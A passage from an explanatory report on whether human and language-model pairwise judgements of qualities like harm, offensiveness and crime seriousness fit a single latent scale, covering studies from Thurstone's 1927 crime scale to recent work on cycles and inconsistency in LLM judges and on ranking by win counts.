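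In this example, the extra detail changes the source of the error but not its size. Dong and colleagues prove that if a richer representation preserves all the old distinctions, the squared error from merging responses can't increase. For cycles, they prove only that a lower bound on the frequency can't decrease, though the actual frequency might. The agreement cost, like the cyclic part of the Hodge decomposition, reflects any misfit to the logistic curve as well as cycles.

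They measured both parts on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human preferences between chatbot dialogues. As the representation became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that the richest representation can be a poor choice. But a scoring function could always ignore the additional features, so with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the lowest achievable total can't rise. Where the total did rise, it was presumably because of how the scores were fitted or restricted, and not the cycles alone.

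The joke and sushi data come closest to isolating disagreement between people. The researchers derived each person's comparisons from that person's own ratings or ranking, so nobody could contradict themselves. Any loss of agreement that isn't due to the logistic curve or imperfect fitting must therefore come from combining people who each have a consistent order.

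## How consistent are people when they compare vague qualities?

Large groups of people rank vague qualities quite consistently, even though two people judging the same pair often disagree. Whether this supports a latent scale depends on what "consistently" means, because researchers measure at least four things:

- Agreement between judges is how often two annotators make the same choice about the same pair.
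- Self-agreement is how often one annotator repeats her choice when she sees the pair again.
- Transitivity is whether her choices about different pairs fit together. If she picks the plan for a robbery as more harmful than the hint about cash, and the hint as more harmful than the insult, she should also pick the plan over the insult.
- Reproducibility is how closely the ranking from one panel of annotators matches the ranking from another.

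Only transitivity tests directly for a scale. Annotators who each have a scale may still disagree with each other, like the three who ranked the insult, the hint and the rumour by different priorities. An annotator who always picks whichever response is worse on most criteria can repeat her choices perfectly, and those choices can still form a cycle. Reproducibility depends largely on panel size, since averages become more stable as panels grow, whether or not the choices come from a scale. Transitivity is itself necessary for a scale but not sufficient, as the example of the four cars showed.

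### Nineteen offences

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone applied his model to the seriousness of crimes. He had no doubt that the way we speak about offences implies a continuum of seriousness. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, forgery, kidnapping and homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, guessing when the two seemed equal.

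After fitting the model, Thurstone compared its predictions with the students' choices. It predicted, for example, that 83% of them would judge seduction more serious than forgery, and 82% did. Many other predictions were closer, some were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. He considered this as close as one could expect with 266 judges, which is roughly right. The standard error of a share near 50% is about 3 points, so one or two errors of 8 points or more would be unsurprising among 171 pairs. But shares closer to 0% or 100% vary less, and he gave no formal test. The fit also looks better than it would on new data, because he estimated each offence's position and spread from the same choices he then predicted.

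One pair of offences had the opposite order on the scale from the students' direct judgements. When students compared homicide with rape, 56% judged homicide more serious, but rape ranked highest on the scale because of its results against the other offences. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable, and a 56% majority is only about two standard errors from an even split. It could also be a real reversal, like the one in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, where the response with the highest Borda count loses a direct comparison.

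Clyde Coombs repeated the study in 1966. Stone (2000) repeated it again in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, using the same pairs and definitions with 260 college students. Homicide ranked as the most serious crime in both repeats. Stone's scale values had a correlation of 0.51 with those of 1927, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, which seems generous, since one set of values accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Bootlegging was the clearest outlier, as students in the 1920s took it much more seriously. A modest correlation across seventy years is not an argument against a scale, because the later students may have had an equally orderly but different view of crime.

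In *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, Trynes (1993) had 78 students and soldiers in New Zealand judge all 45 pairs of ten crimes. They agreed unanimously or nearly so on so many pairs that the ordinary calculation did not work, and Trynes had to use a version for incomplete data. In a second experiment, 51 people judged a milder and a graver version of each crime, which differed in how much injury or financial loss the victim suffered. Changing the amount of harm systematically moved a crime along the scale. This suggests that judgements of seriousness track the amount of injury or loss within one kind of crime, but it does not show whether injury and loss are amounts of the same thing.

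### One person at a time

Thurstone's model describes one observer who judges the same pair repeatedly. His data came from 266 people who judged each pair once, and he admitted that treating their answers as one person's repeated judgements was a weak point in his argument.

*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) looked at what this pooling hides. Eighty students compared all pairs of ten crimes, choosing the more serious one and estimating how much more serious it was. The pooled choices fitted Thurstone's model excellently and gave a scale similar to the earlier ones, but the individual data were much less tidy. According to Borg, 69% of the averaged data came from combining distinct subgroups of people who divided the crimes into sets that they could not compare in seriousness. For instance, someone might rank violent crimes against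 each other and frauds against each other, but have no view on whether a given assault is worse than a given fraud. Borg concluded that the scale is a regularity of the population.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a scale that fits a group's choices well also exists in the minds of individuals. People who can't compare two crimes will still pick one if they have to, and a model can fit the percentages that result from enough of these choices.

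People who can compare every crime may still lack a common scale of seriousness. Borg, Hermann and Bilsky (2022), in *The perceived seriousness of crimes*, note that researchers rarely test whether ratings of seriousness form a single dimension. They cite an earlier study in which each person's ratings correlated, on average, only 0.54 with the sample's mean ratings. Their own model, based on ratings by about 8,300 residents of three German cities, places crimes at fixed points on a two-dimensional map and each person on the same map. The further a crime is from a person, the more serious that person considers it.

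They report that such a map describes the ratings accurately. On this account, each person has a scale, which is her distance from each crime, but people at different places on the map can put the crimes in different orders. This is a more favourable picture of individuals than the one from 1988. However, a rating form makes people give every crime a number, so it cannot show that someone finds two of them incomparable.

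### Do individuals choose in cycles?

In the best-known experiment on cycles in individual choice, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used a series of five gambles. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. The shaded part of a disc showed the chance of winning, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to go by the prize when they compared neighbours and by the chance of winning when they compared the first gamble with the last. This is much like the car buyer's rule.

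From 18 students, he selected eight whose choices in a preliminary session leaned this way and had them judge every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight tended to prefer each gamble to the next in the series, but to prefer the last to the first.

Later researchers doubted that this showed intransitive preferences. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one of the eight students. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that even a real violation would not show that anyone's preferences were cyclic at any moment, because people may rank the same options differently on different occasions.

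Suppose an annotator's ranking of three responses varies like this:

| Ranking, from least to most harmful | How often she holds it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 25% |
| C, A, B | 25% |
| C, B, A | 10% |

Suppose a person's ranking of A, B and C changes from time to time but is always transitive. She could still judge A less harmful than B 65% of the time, B less harmful than C 65% of the time, and C less harmful than A 60% of the time, so her majority choices would form a cycle. Her choices would rule out such a mixture of rankings only if they violated the triangle condition, which applies to one person's changing rankings as well as to a panel. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences.

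Their argument supports transitivity much more than it supports a latent scale. The annotator in the table has a ranking of the items each time she judges, but no fixed set of scores can reproduce her choices, whatever the link function. Someone who thinks mainly of severity on some occasions and of likelihood on others could easily judge this way.

### Offensive and harmful text

Agreement about offensive text can be very low. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people whether each of 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Of the participants, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 saw no definition.

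The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for most purposes. The definition didn't consistently improve agreement. But the share of people who called a tweet hate speech was very similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.895 across the 20 tweets.

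Averaging explains most of this contrast. If r is the reliability of one person's judgements, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over k people:

reliability of the average = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If r is 0.2, roughly the same as the alphas, and each group has 28 people, the formula gives 5.6/6.4, or about 0.88. So a correlation of nearly 0.9 between groups is about what we should expect even when individuals agree only slightly more than chance. The correlation shows that the tweets differ in how many people object to them, but not that any one person could place them reliably on a scale.

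Those yes-or-no questions and ratings left each participant to decide where "hate speech" begins. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used comparisons to avoid that decision. They showed 6,000 Reddit comments to 725 crowdworkers in sets of four, and the workers picked the most and the least offensive comment in each set. Each comment appeared in eight different sets, and six people judged each set. A comment's score was the share of times workers picked it as most offensive minus the share of times they picked it as least offensive.

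To measure reproducibility, Hada and colleagues randomly split the judgements of each set into halves and scored the comments from each half. Over 100 splits, the average correlation between the two halves was 0.88 for the scores and 0.86 for the rankings. They argue that ordinary measures of agreement don't suit comparisons, because disagreement about two comments is a useful sign that the comments are about equally offensive. As with ties, that is reasonable only when people disagree because the comments are close.

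The method also hides some of the evidence needed to test for a scale. A worker who picks the most and the least offensive of four comments cannot produce a cycle within that set, however she thinks about them. The researchers threw out all the work of anyone whose answers matched the researchers' on less than 70% of a set of check questions. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove people with an unusual idea of what is offensive.

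For the dataset in the bank example, Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which they call poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The comparison used about 320 pairs from both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the figure isn't for harm alone, and they suspected the sample was unusually difficult. An agreement of 63% could mean that in every pair, three-quarters of people favour the same response, since 0.75² + 0.25² is 62.5%. It could also mean that everyone agrees on a quarter of the pairs and guesses on the rest, which gives 62.5% too. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model would give the same moderate gap in every pair in the first case, and a mixture of huge gaps and none in the second.

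Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement. When they tried having workers review each other's conversations, they found that people who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement because the choice between responses was harder, so low agreement did not reliably identify bad work.

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected rankings specifically for harm. They took prompts from Anthropic's dataset and gave each to three small language models, Mistral, MPT and StableLM. Seventeen pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt. They gave harmless responses a 0 and ranked the harmful ones without ties, using higher numbers for greater harm. After cleaning, 984 prompts remained. The students found 58% of Mistral's responses harmful, 61% of MPT's and 49% of StableLM's.

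Atil and colleagues also averaged the ranks, which gave 1.01 for Mistral, 1.01 for MPT and 0.80 for StableLM. These averages are hard to interpret because, as the researchers note, a 1 is the lowest rank when all three responses are harmful and the highest when the other two are harmless. The percentages don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether the students considered a response harmful at all.

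Each pair of students agreed on a joint answer, so we can't tell from the data how often they disagreed. As a check, two experts ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. The overlap between their rankings and the students' was 0.66 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two random orders of three items would score about 0.67 on average if the measure weighted every rank equally. The real baseline is different because many responses were harmless and have no rank, so we can't learn much from the figure about how well the experts and students agreed.

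Testing for a scale of harm would require the same people to compare every pair in a set of responses, preferably more than once. Trynes had people compare every pair in a set of crimes once. With ten responses there are 45 pairs and 120 triples, and someone choosing at random would produce cycles in about 30 of the triples. An annotator who produced only two or three cycles would clearly have something close to an order. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Atil and colleagues collected such data. The workers in the first study saw each response in only one pair, and the students in the second ranked three responses at once, which makes cycles impossible.

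### Is comparing more reliable than rating?

Comparing seems to be more reliable than rating for short, simple material. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares two ways of scoring 3,207 English words and short phrases by how positive they are. In one, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Both used the same total number of annotations.

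When the researchers split the annotations into random halves, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as ratings. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

The test somewhat favours best-worst choices, because each one requires reading four terms and orders five of the six pairs among them, while a rating covers one term. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure the difference in effort. They also had workers rate 180 terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average. They report this self-agreement only for ratings, so it doesn't show that people are more consistent when they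 compare. Many of the changes might also have left the terms in the same order.

The advantage disappeared in a study of chatbot responses. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. The same two students judged each pair in two formats. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and either picked the better one and marked it as a little or much better, or picked neither.

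Students agreed with each other about as much when they rated responses as when they compared them in pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance and penalises large disagreements more, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for paired judgements. If we use the ratings only to work out which response each student preferred, two students agreed on 54% of the pairs, against 59% when they compared the responses directly. Both percentages count "neither" as a third possible answer. The students judged "quality" in general, which Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left undefined, so the results might be different for a question about harm.

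These findings don't really conflict with those on words and phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured how reproducible scores were when averaged over many workers, while Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement between two individuals. Responses are also longer than phrases and can be good or bad in more ways. But Dsouza and Kovatchev's study does undermine the general assumption that people agree more easily on comparisons than on ratings.

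Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each student's ratings with the same student's direct choices. The two formats gave the same preference in 60% of cases, and the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that did so in the other. They conclude that the formats may measure different things. That may be right, but nobody judged the same item twice in the same format, so people's ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the mismatch. With only two judges per pair, chance also partly determines which pairs look controversial.

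In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover found that ratings and direct comparisons implied conflicting preferences in about 60% of cases. Guessing between two options would produce a conflict only half the time, so the figure presumably includes many pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. The conflicts also had a pattern, which suggests that the formats differ. People gave higher ratings to denser responses, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two responses directly.

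If the weights change with the format, an annotator could be perfectly transitive within each format and still not use the same scale of quality in both. The same could happen with harm. Someone who rates the insult on its own may react mostly to its cruelty, but find it trivial next to advice on when to rob a bank.

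## How consistent are language models as judges?

Language models that compare responses in pairs rarely choose in outright cycles, but their choices seldom fit a single scale exactly. Their consistency matters because models now supply many of the comparisons used in training. Anthropic's use of a model to judge harmlessness was an early example. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, name Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as more recent systems whose training relied on pairwise judgements by a model. (This is not the team that proved the theorem about Condorcet cycles.)

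Model judges are also easier to test than people, because a developer can have a model judge every pair in a set many times. The studies of human judgements of harm lacked this kind of data.

### How often do model judges choose in cycles?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for testing chatbots. For each instruction, a judge compared the responses of three systems in pairs. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023, at the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They then counted the instructions on which those preferences were not transitive:

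| Quality of the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| First far ahead of second, second far ahead of third | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that guessed would produce cyclic preferences 25% of the time, so by this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing. It mostly reacted to the order of the responses. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order reversed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo had less of this position bias but still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias can't be the only cause of cycles.

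GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, became about twice as common when all three systems were close in quality. A noisy scale would produce this pattern, because noise reverses small differences more easily than large ones. A judge with several criteria would too, since the criteria are more likely to conflict when no response is clearly better overall. Xu and colleagues suspect that close responses sometimes really do form cycles, but the pattern isn't evidence for that explanation over noise.

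The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions to get one win rate for each pair of systems, but smaller departures from a latent scale remained. On such a scale, two systems that tie must do equally well against a third. GPT-4-Turbo, which was a contestant as well as the judge, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Differences like this affect leaderboards that compare every system with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 systems this way, using each in turn as the opponent, only a fifth of the systems kept the same position throughout.

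Liu and colleagues tested newer judges by measuring the cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts on which a judge's choices among four responses contain a cycle. Leading judges had rates of 5% to 9%, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Guessing on all six pairs would give 62.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for three responses, because four responses contain four triples, each of which could form a cycle.

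A low cycle rate doesn't always mean a better judge. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B several versions of the judging instructions. With one version, its cycle rate was 6.7% and it agreed with the benchmark's labels 85.7% of the time. With another, its cycle rate fell to 2.3% and its agreement fell to 76.8%. They explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties. Their measure ignores ties, so a judge that often declares a tie makes fewer choices that could form a cycle.

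### Are the cycles noise?

Liu and colleagues treat cycles mainly as random error. In their model, the responses to a prompt have a true ranking, and each judgement independently agrees with it with the same probability, which is above one half. A small error rate is enough to produce cycles as often as observed. With four responses and no ties, an error rate of 1.7% per comparison gives cycles on about 5% of prompts, and 3.2% gives about 9%.

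Qwen3-32B disagreed with the benchmark's labels much more often than that, about 14% of the time with the first version of the instructions. If it had made independent errors at that rate on every pair, about a third of the prompts would have had cycles, but only 6.7% did. Most of its errors must therefore have been consistent with some ranking, though not the right one. A judge that always prefers the longer response, for example, makes many mistakes but never produces a cycle.

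To remove the cycles, Liu and colleagues find a ranking that agrees with most of the judgements and delete the judgements that conflict with it. Each response's score is then its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Qwen3-14B trained on these scores reached 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 51.6% when trained on plain win rates. Reversing the conflicting judgements instead of deleting them gave 51.0%. They take this as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty rather than firm but mistaken preferences.

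The differences are small, given that runs of the same method typically varied by about one percentage point. Even a large gain would not show whether the cycles are noise, because this kind of training needs one number per response, and removing contradictions might therefore help whatever their cause.

Repeating the questions is a better test. If a judge's errors vary randomly between answers, they average out over many repetitions, so any misfit that remains must have another cause.

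Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, in dilemmas from an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has the larger population
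- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

They repeated every comparison in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and labelled the two options with random letters.

Their test measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by Borda count, took every set of three in that order, and recorded how many percentage points the first item's win rate against the third fell below the level that strong stochastic transitivity requires. They then simulated 1,000 datasets to estimate the average shortfall from noise alone. In the simulations, an item's chance of beating another depended only on the gap between their Borda counts, following the increasing curve that best fitted the real choices.

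The real shortfalls were larger than noise would explain. The table gives the average excess, in percentage points, for a typical combination of wording and order. Chawla and colleagues don't report the figure for Qwen 3.6 on half-lives.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
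| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | – |

Every excess in the table is statistically significant, even though the researchers calculated the excesses separately for each wording and order. They conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the choices, whatever the link function.

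Gaps between Borda counts only approximate gaps between latent scores, but this seems a minor problem. Apart from noise, the simulated choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as do choices from any latent scale, so the approximation affects only the estimate of how large a shortfall noise produces.

The letters are a more serious concern. In Chawla and colleagues' step-by-step procedure, each pair gets two random letters, which stay with the same two items through all the repetitions. If one of those letters is B, a model biased towards B would lean towards the same item every time. Neither repeating the judgement nor fixing the wording and order can remove this bias. The researchers mention that they could repeat the test with the labels held fixed, but they didn't.

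A model's errors can follow no pattern across pairs but recur whenever it judges the same pair. The test counts such errors as structure, although they needn't reflect any coherent view. Even so, Chawla and colleagues have better evidence than Liu and colleagues, who assume that the errors are random. If the letters didn't cause the result, random fluctuation alone doesn't explain these seven models' choices.

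### One model with several orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several orderings of the items and uses one of them for each answer. This is equivalent to treating the model as a panel of annotators who each have a consistent ranking, or as one annotator whose ranking changes. The researchers find this plausible because language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

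They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the mixture first picks ordering k with probability w(k). With probability α(k) it then tosses a fair coin, because models sometimes say that they are choosing at random. Otherwise it follows the scores of ordering k:

P(A beats B) = the sum over k of w(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ( s(A, k) − s(B, k) ) ]

To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gain was largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

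They also applied the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine and found three orderings of whom to spare. The largest, with a weight of 59%, resembles the single ordering they found for Gemma 4, which ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4's. The choices come from many people, so we can't tell from the fit alone whether different groups hold different orderings or individuals switch between them.

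The mixture doesn't explain all of the misfit. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture had essentially one ordering, yet the earlier test rejected a single scale in all nine. They include Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine, with an excess shortfall of 3.3 points, and OLMo 3 on half-lives, with 7.7 points. The choices in these nine cases could come from a rule that switches between criteria, like the car buyer's, or from errors tied to particular pairs. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings, such as signs in the models' written reasoning.

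### Misjudging things that do have a scale

Whatever the explanation, language models can be inconsistent when they compare the populations of cities or the half-lives of isotopes, even though both quantities have a meaningful zero and a natural unit. A model's inconsistent judgements of harmfulness therefore give us no reason to conclude that harmfulness lacks a scale.

The misfit isn't reliably smaller for the factual questions. Five of the six models with figures for both half-lives and jokes were further from a scale on half-lives. Gemma 4 had almost the same excess on half-lives as on the moral dilemmas. Six of the seven models had their largest excess on the moral dilemmas, which might suggest that moral judgements have less of a common scale. But the size of the shortfalls also depends on how decisive a model is in each task, so comparisons between tasks are rough.

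Chawla and colleagues attribute inconsistency on the factual questions to persistent confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1's dominant ordering of 50 US cities by population puts Denver, the 19th largest, in 41st place. Two of its other orderings, with weights of 29% and 12%, put Denver third, almost level with New York. By contrast, Qwen 3.6 was almost perfectly consistent about populations, with an excess of 0.02 points, presumably because it had learned them well.

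They interpret several orderings as confusion when the question is factual and as a plurality of values when it is moral or aesthetic. That may be right, but the statistical pattern is the same in both cases. We can call DeepSeek-R1's orderings confused because we can check Denver's position against the census. We have no comparable reference for harm, so if a judge ranks the insult above the hint in one ordering and below it in another, we can't tell from the choices alone whether it is applying two reasonable priorities or has misunderstood one of the responses.

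### How one set of scores can predict 94% of choices

Other experiments seem to show that a single scale describes models' choices very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality or another. The four kinds of outcome concerned religions, animal species, countries and political policies. For each model and kind of outcome, they fitted scores with a version of Thurstone's model and used them to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and between 88.9% and 100% of the time in each of the 28 cases.

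Scores can predict judgements accurately even when they detectably misfit the win rates, because accuracy only requires them to pick the more likely winner. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time and A beats C 85% of the time. Scores that rank them A, B, C pick the more likely winner in every pair, so if all pairs are equally common, they are right about 92% of the time, the highest accuracy possible. But no latent scale fits these rates, because it would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time. With 200 judgements of each pair, the 10-point shortfall would be more than three standard errors.

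Even a few choices that contradict a ranking can create many cycles while barely reducing how accurately the ranking predicts a judge's choices. Suppose a judge follows one ranking of 50 items, except that it prefers the 40th item to the 10th. The ranking predicts 1,224 of the 1,225 pairs correctly, but the one exception forms a cycle with each of the 29 items ranked between those two.

The difficulty of the comparisons also matters. Three of the four kinds of outcome in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment involve numbers of lives saved, and large differences in those numbers presumably make many choices easy. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for policies, which involve no such numbers.

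Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the scores predict anything besides choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and promised that the best entry would bring about a certain outcome. Blind judges preferred text written for a high-scoring outcome over text written for a low-scoring one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The scores summarise the models' choices well, but in this experiment they didn't work as a measure of motivation.

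### When the order holds but the amounts don't

A judge can put everything in a consistent order and still give inconsistent answers about how large the differences are. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for this problem in judgements about money. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel. They also showed the models two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

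Suppose a model's answers put the most someone would pay at $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300, the person should then be indifferent between the flights when Y costs $350, a difference of $50. If the model's answer is $80 when asked for that difference directly, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers, even though both kinds of question rank Y above X. Answers to one kind of question can also conflict. If Y is worth $50 more than X, and flight Z is worth $50 more than Y, then Z should be worth $100 more than X. An answer of $70 would preserve the ranking but not match the sum of the two differences.

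The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and by the person's preferences. For five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, even the best-fitting values missed the answers by more than chance would explain in all nine groups. This happened in only four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B, but that doesn't make it the most consistent, because its typical error for hotels was the largest, at about 45% of the price. Across the six models, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels.

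Answers to the two types of question gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite items in only 2% to 13%. The models' answers were therefore inconsistent about amounts far more often than about order.

If a model's answers to the two types of question disagree, it might have a separate scale for each, much as people seem to weigh qualities differently when they rate and when they compare. Separate scales can't explain why gaps fail to add up within one type of question. Ford and colleagues found this failure in 6% to 69% of the sums they checked, and it clearly reversed which item was preferred in at most 4%.

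A model could fail in these ways and still rank items perfectly, but the failures are evidence against an interval scale in dollars, at least if a person's gain from an item is its value minus its price, as Ford and colleagues assume. Similarly, a model could rank the refusal, the insult, the hint and the plan in the same order every time and still fail in the same way when asked how much more harmful one is than another. People's answers about what they would pay also depend on the wording, but Ford and colleagues did not ask people their questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

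## Can a model be trained on comparisons without a score?

A developer can rank responses, estimate preference probabilities and train a language model from comparisons without assuming that any response has a latent score. Dropping the assumption does little harm to a ranking, but it makes comparisons that nobody has made much harder to predict, because a score lets the developer use evidence about one pair to predict many others.

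### Ranking by counting wins

The simplest way to rank responses without a scale is to count how many comparisons each one wins. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies an algorithm that does this and uses the results so far to choose which comparisons to request. Suppose we want the five least harmful of 20 responses. In each round, the algorithm pairs every undecided response with another chosen at random and asks which is less harmful. It then updates the undecided response's share of wins and calculates a margin of error for that share. Once the margins of error show that a response is clearly inside or outside the top five, the algorithm records that decision as final and stops testing the response.

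A response's share of wins against random opponents estimates its Borda count. Any set of preference probabilities has Borda counts, so the method works whether or not the preferences are transitive. (It can still rank a response above one that usually beats it.)

The closer the responses are, the more judgements the algorithm needs. If the less harmful of two responses wins 75% of comparisons, a standard bound shows that 24 judgements are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If it wins only 55%, the same bound gives 600, because the margin over an even split is five times smaller and the number of judgements grows with the inverse square of the margin. Heckel and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that works for preferences in general can need fewer comparisons than theirs.

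Heckel and colleagues show that if a latent scale generated the judgements, knowing this and the scale's link function would reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no preference probability is close to 0% or 100%. One reason is that for any achievable set of win shares, some latent-scale model produces exactly the same shares, so assuming a scale doesn't rule out the hard cases. Knowing the link also doesn't make individual judgements less noisy. However, the theorem describes how the number of comparisons grows, and its constants leave room for a worthwhile reduction in practice.

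The exception for near-certain outcomes matters for harmfulness. If the less harmful response always wins, ranking becomes ordinary sorting. Once we know that a refusal beats an insult and the insult beats a plan for a robbery, a scale lets us skip comparing the refusal with the plan. To find the best of n responses in this case, a sorting method needs on the order of n log n comparisons, while the counting method needs on the order of n² log n. Annotators are probably almost unanimous about many pairs like the refusal and the plan, so assuming transitivity could save a lot of work.

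Heckel and colleagues also simulated algorithms searching for the best of ten items. When the data followed a Bradley–Terry model, counting wins needed fewer comparisons than two algorithms designed for that model, except when some outcomes were almost certain. The researchers then replaced some of the preference probabilities with random numbers. Counting still found the item with the highest Borda count, but the other two algorithms needed far more comparisons and often gave the wrong answer, even when the data departed only slightly from the model. The researchers acknowledge that neither algorithm was designed for such data, but developers seldom know in advance whether the model holds.

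### Estimating how often one response beats another

A developer may want the preference probabilities as well as a ranking. Shah and colleagues ask how accurately we can estimate them for all pairs of n items from a single judgement of each pair. They measure the squared error, averaged over the pairs:

| Assumption | Lowest error that any method can guarantee | Error of a practical method |
|---|---|---|
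| Latent scale with a known link | about 1/n | about 1/n |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | between 1/n and (log n)²/n | about 1/√n |
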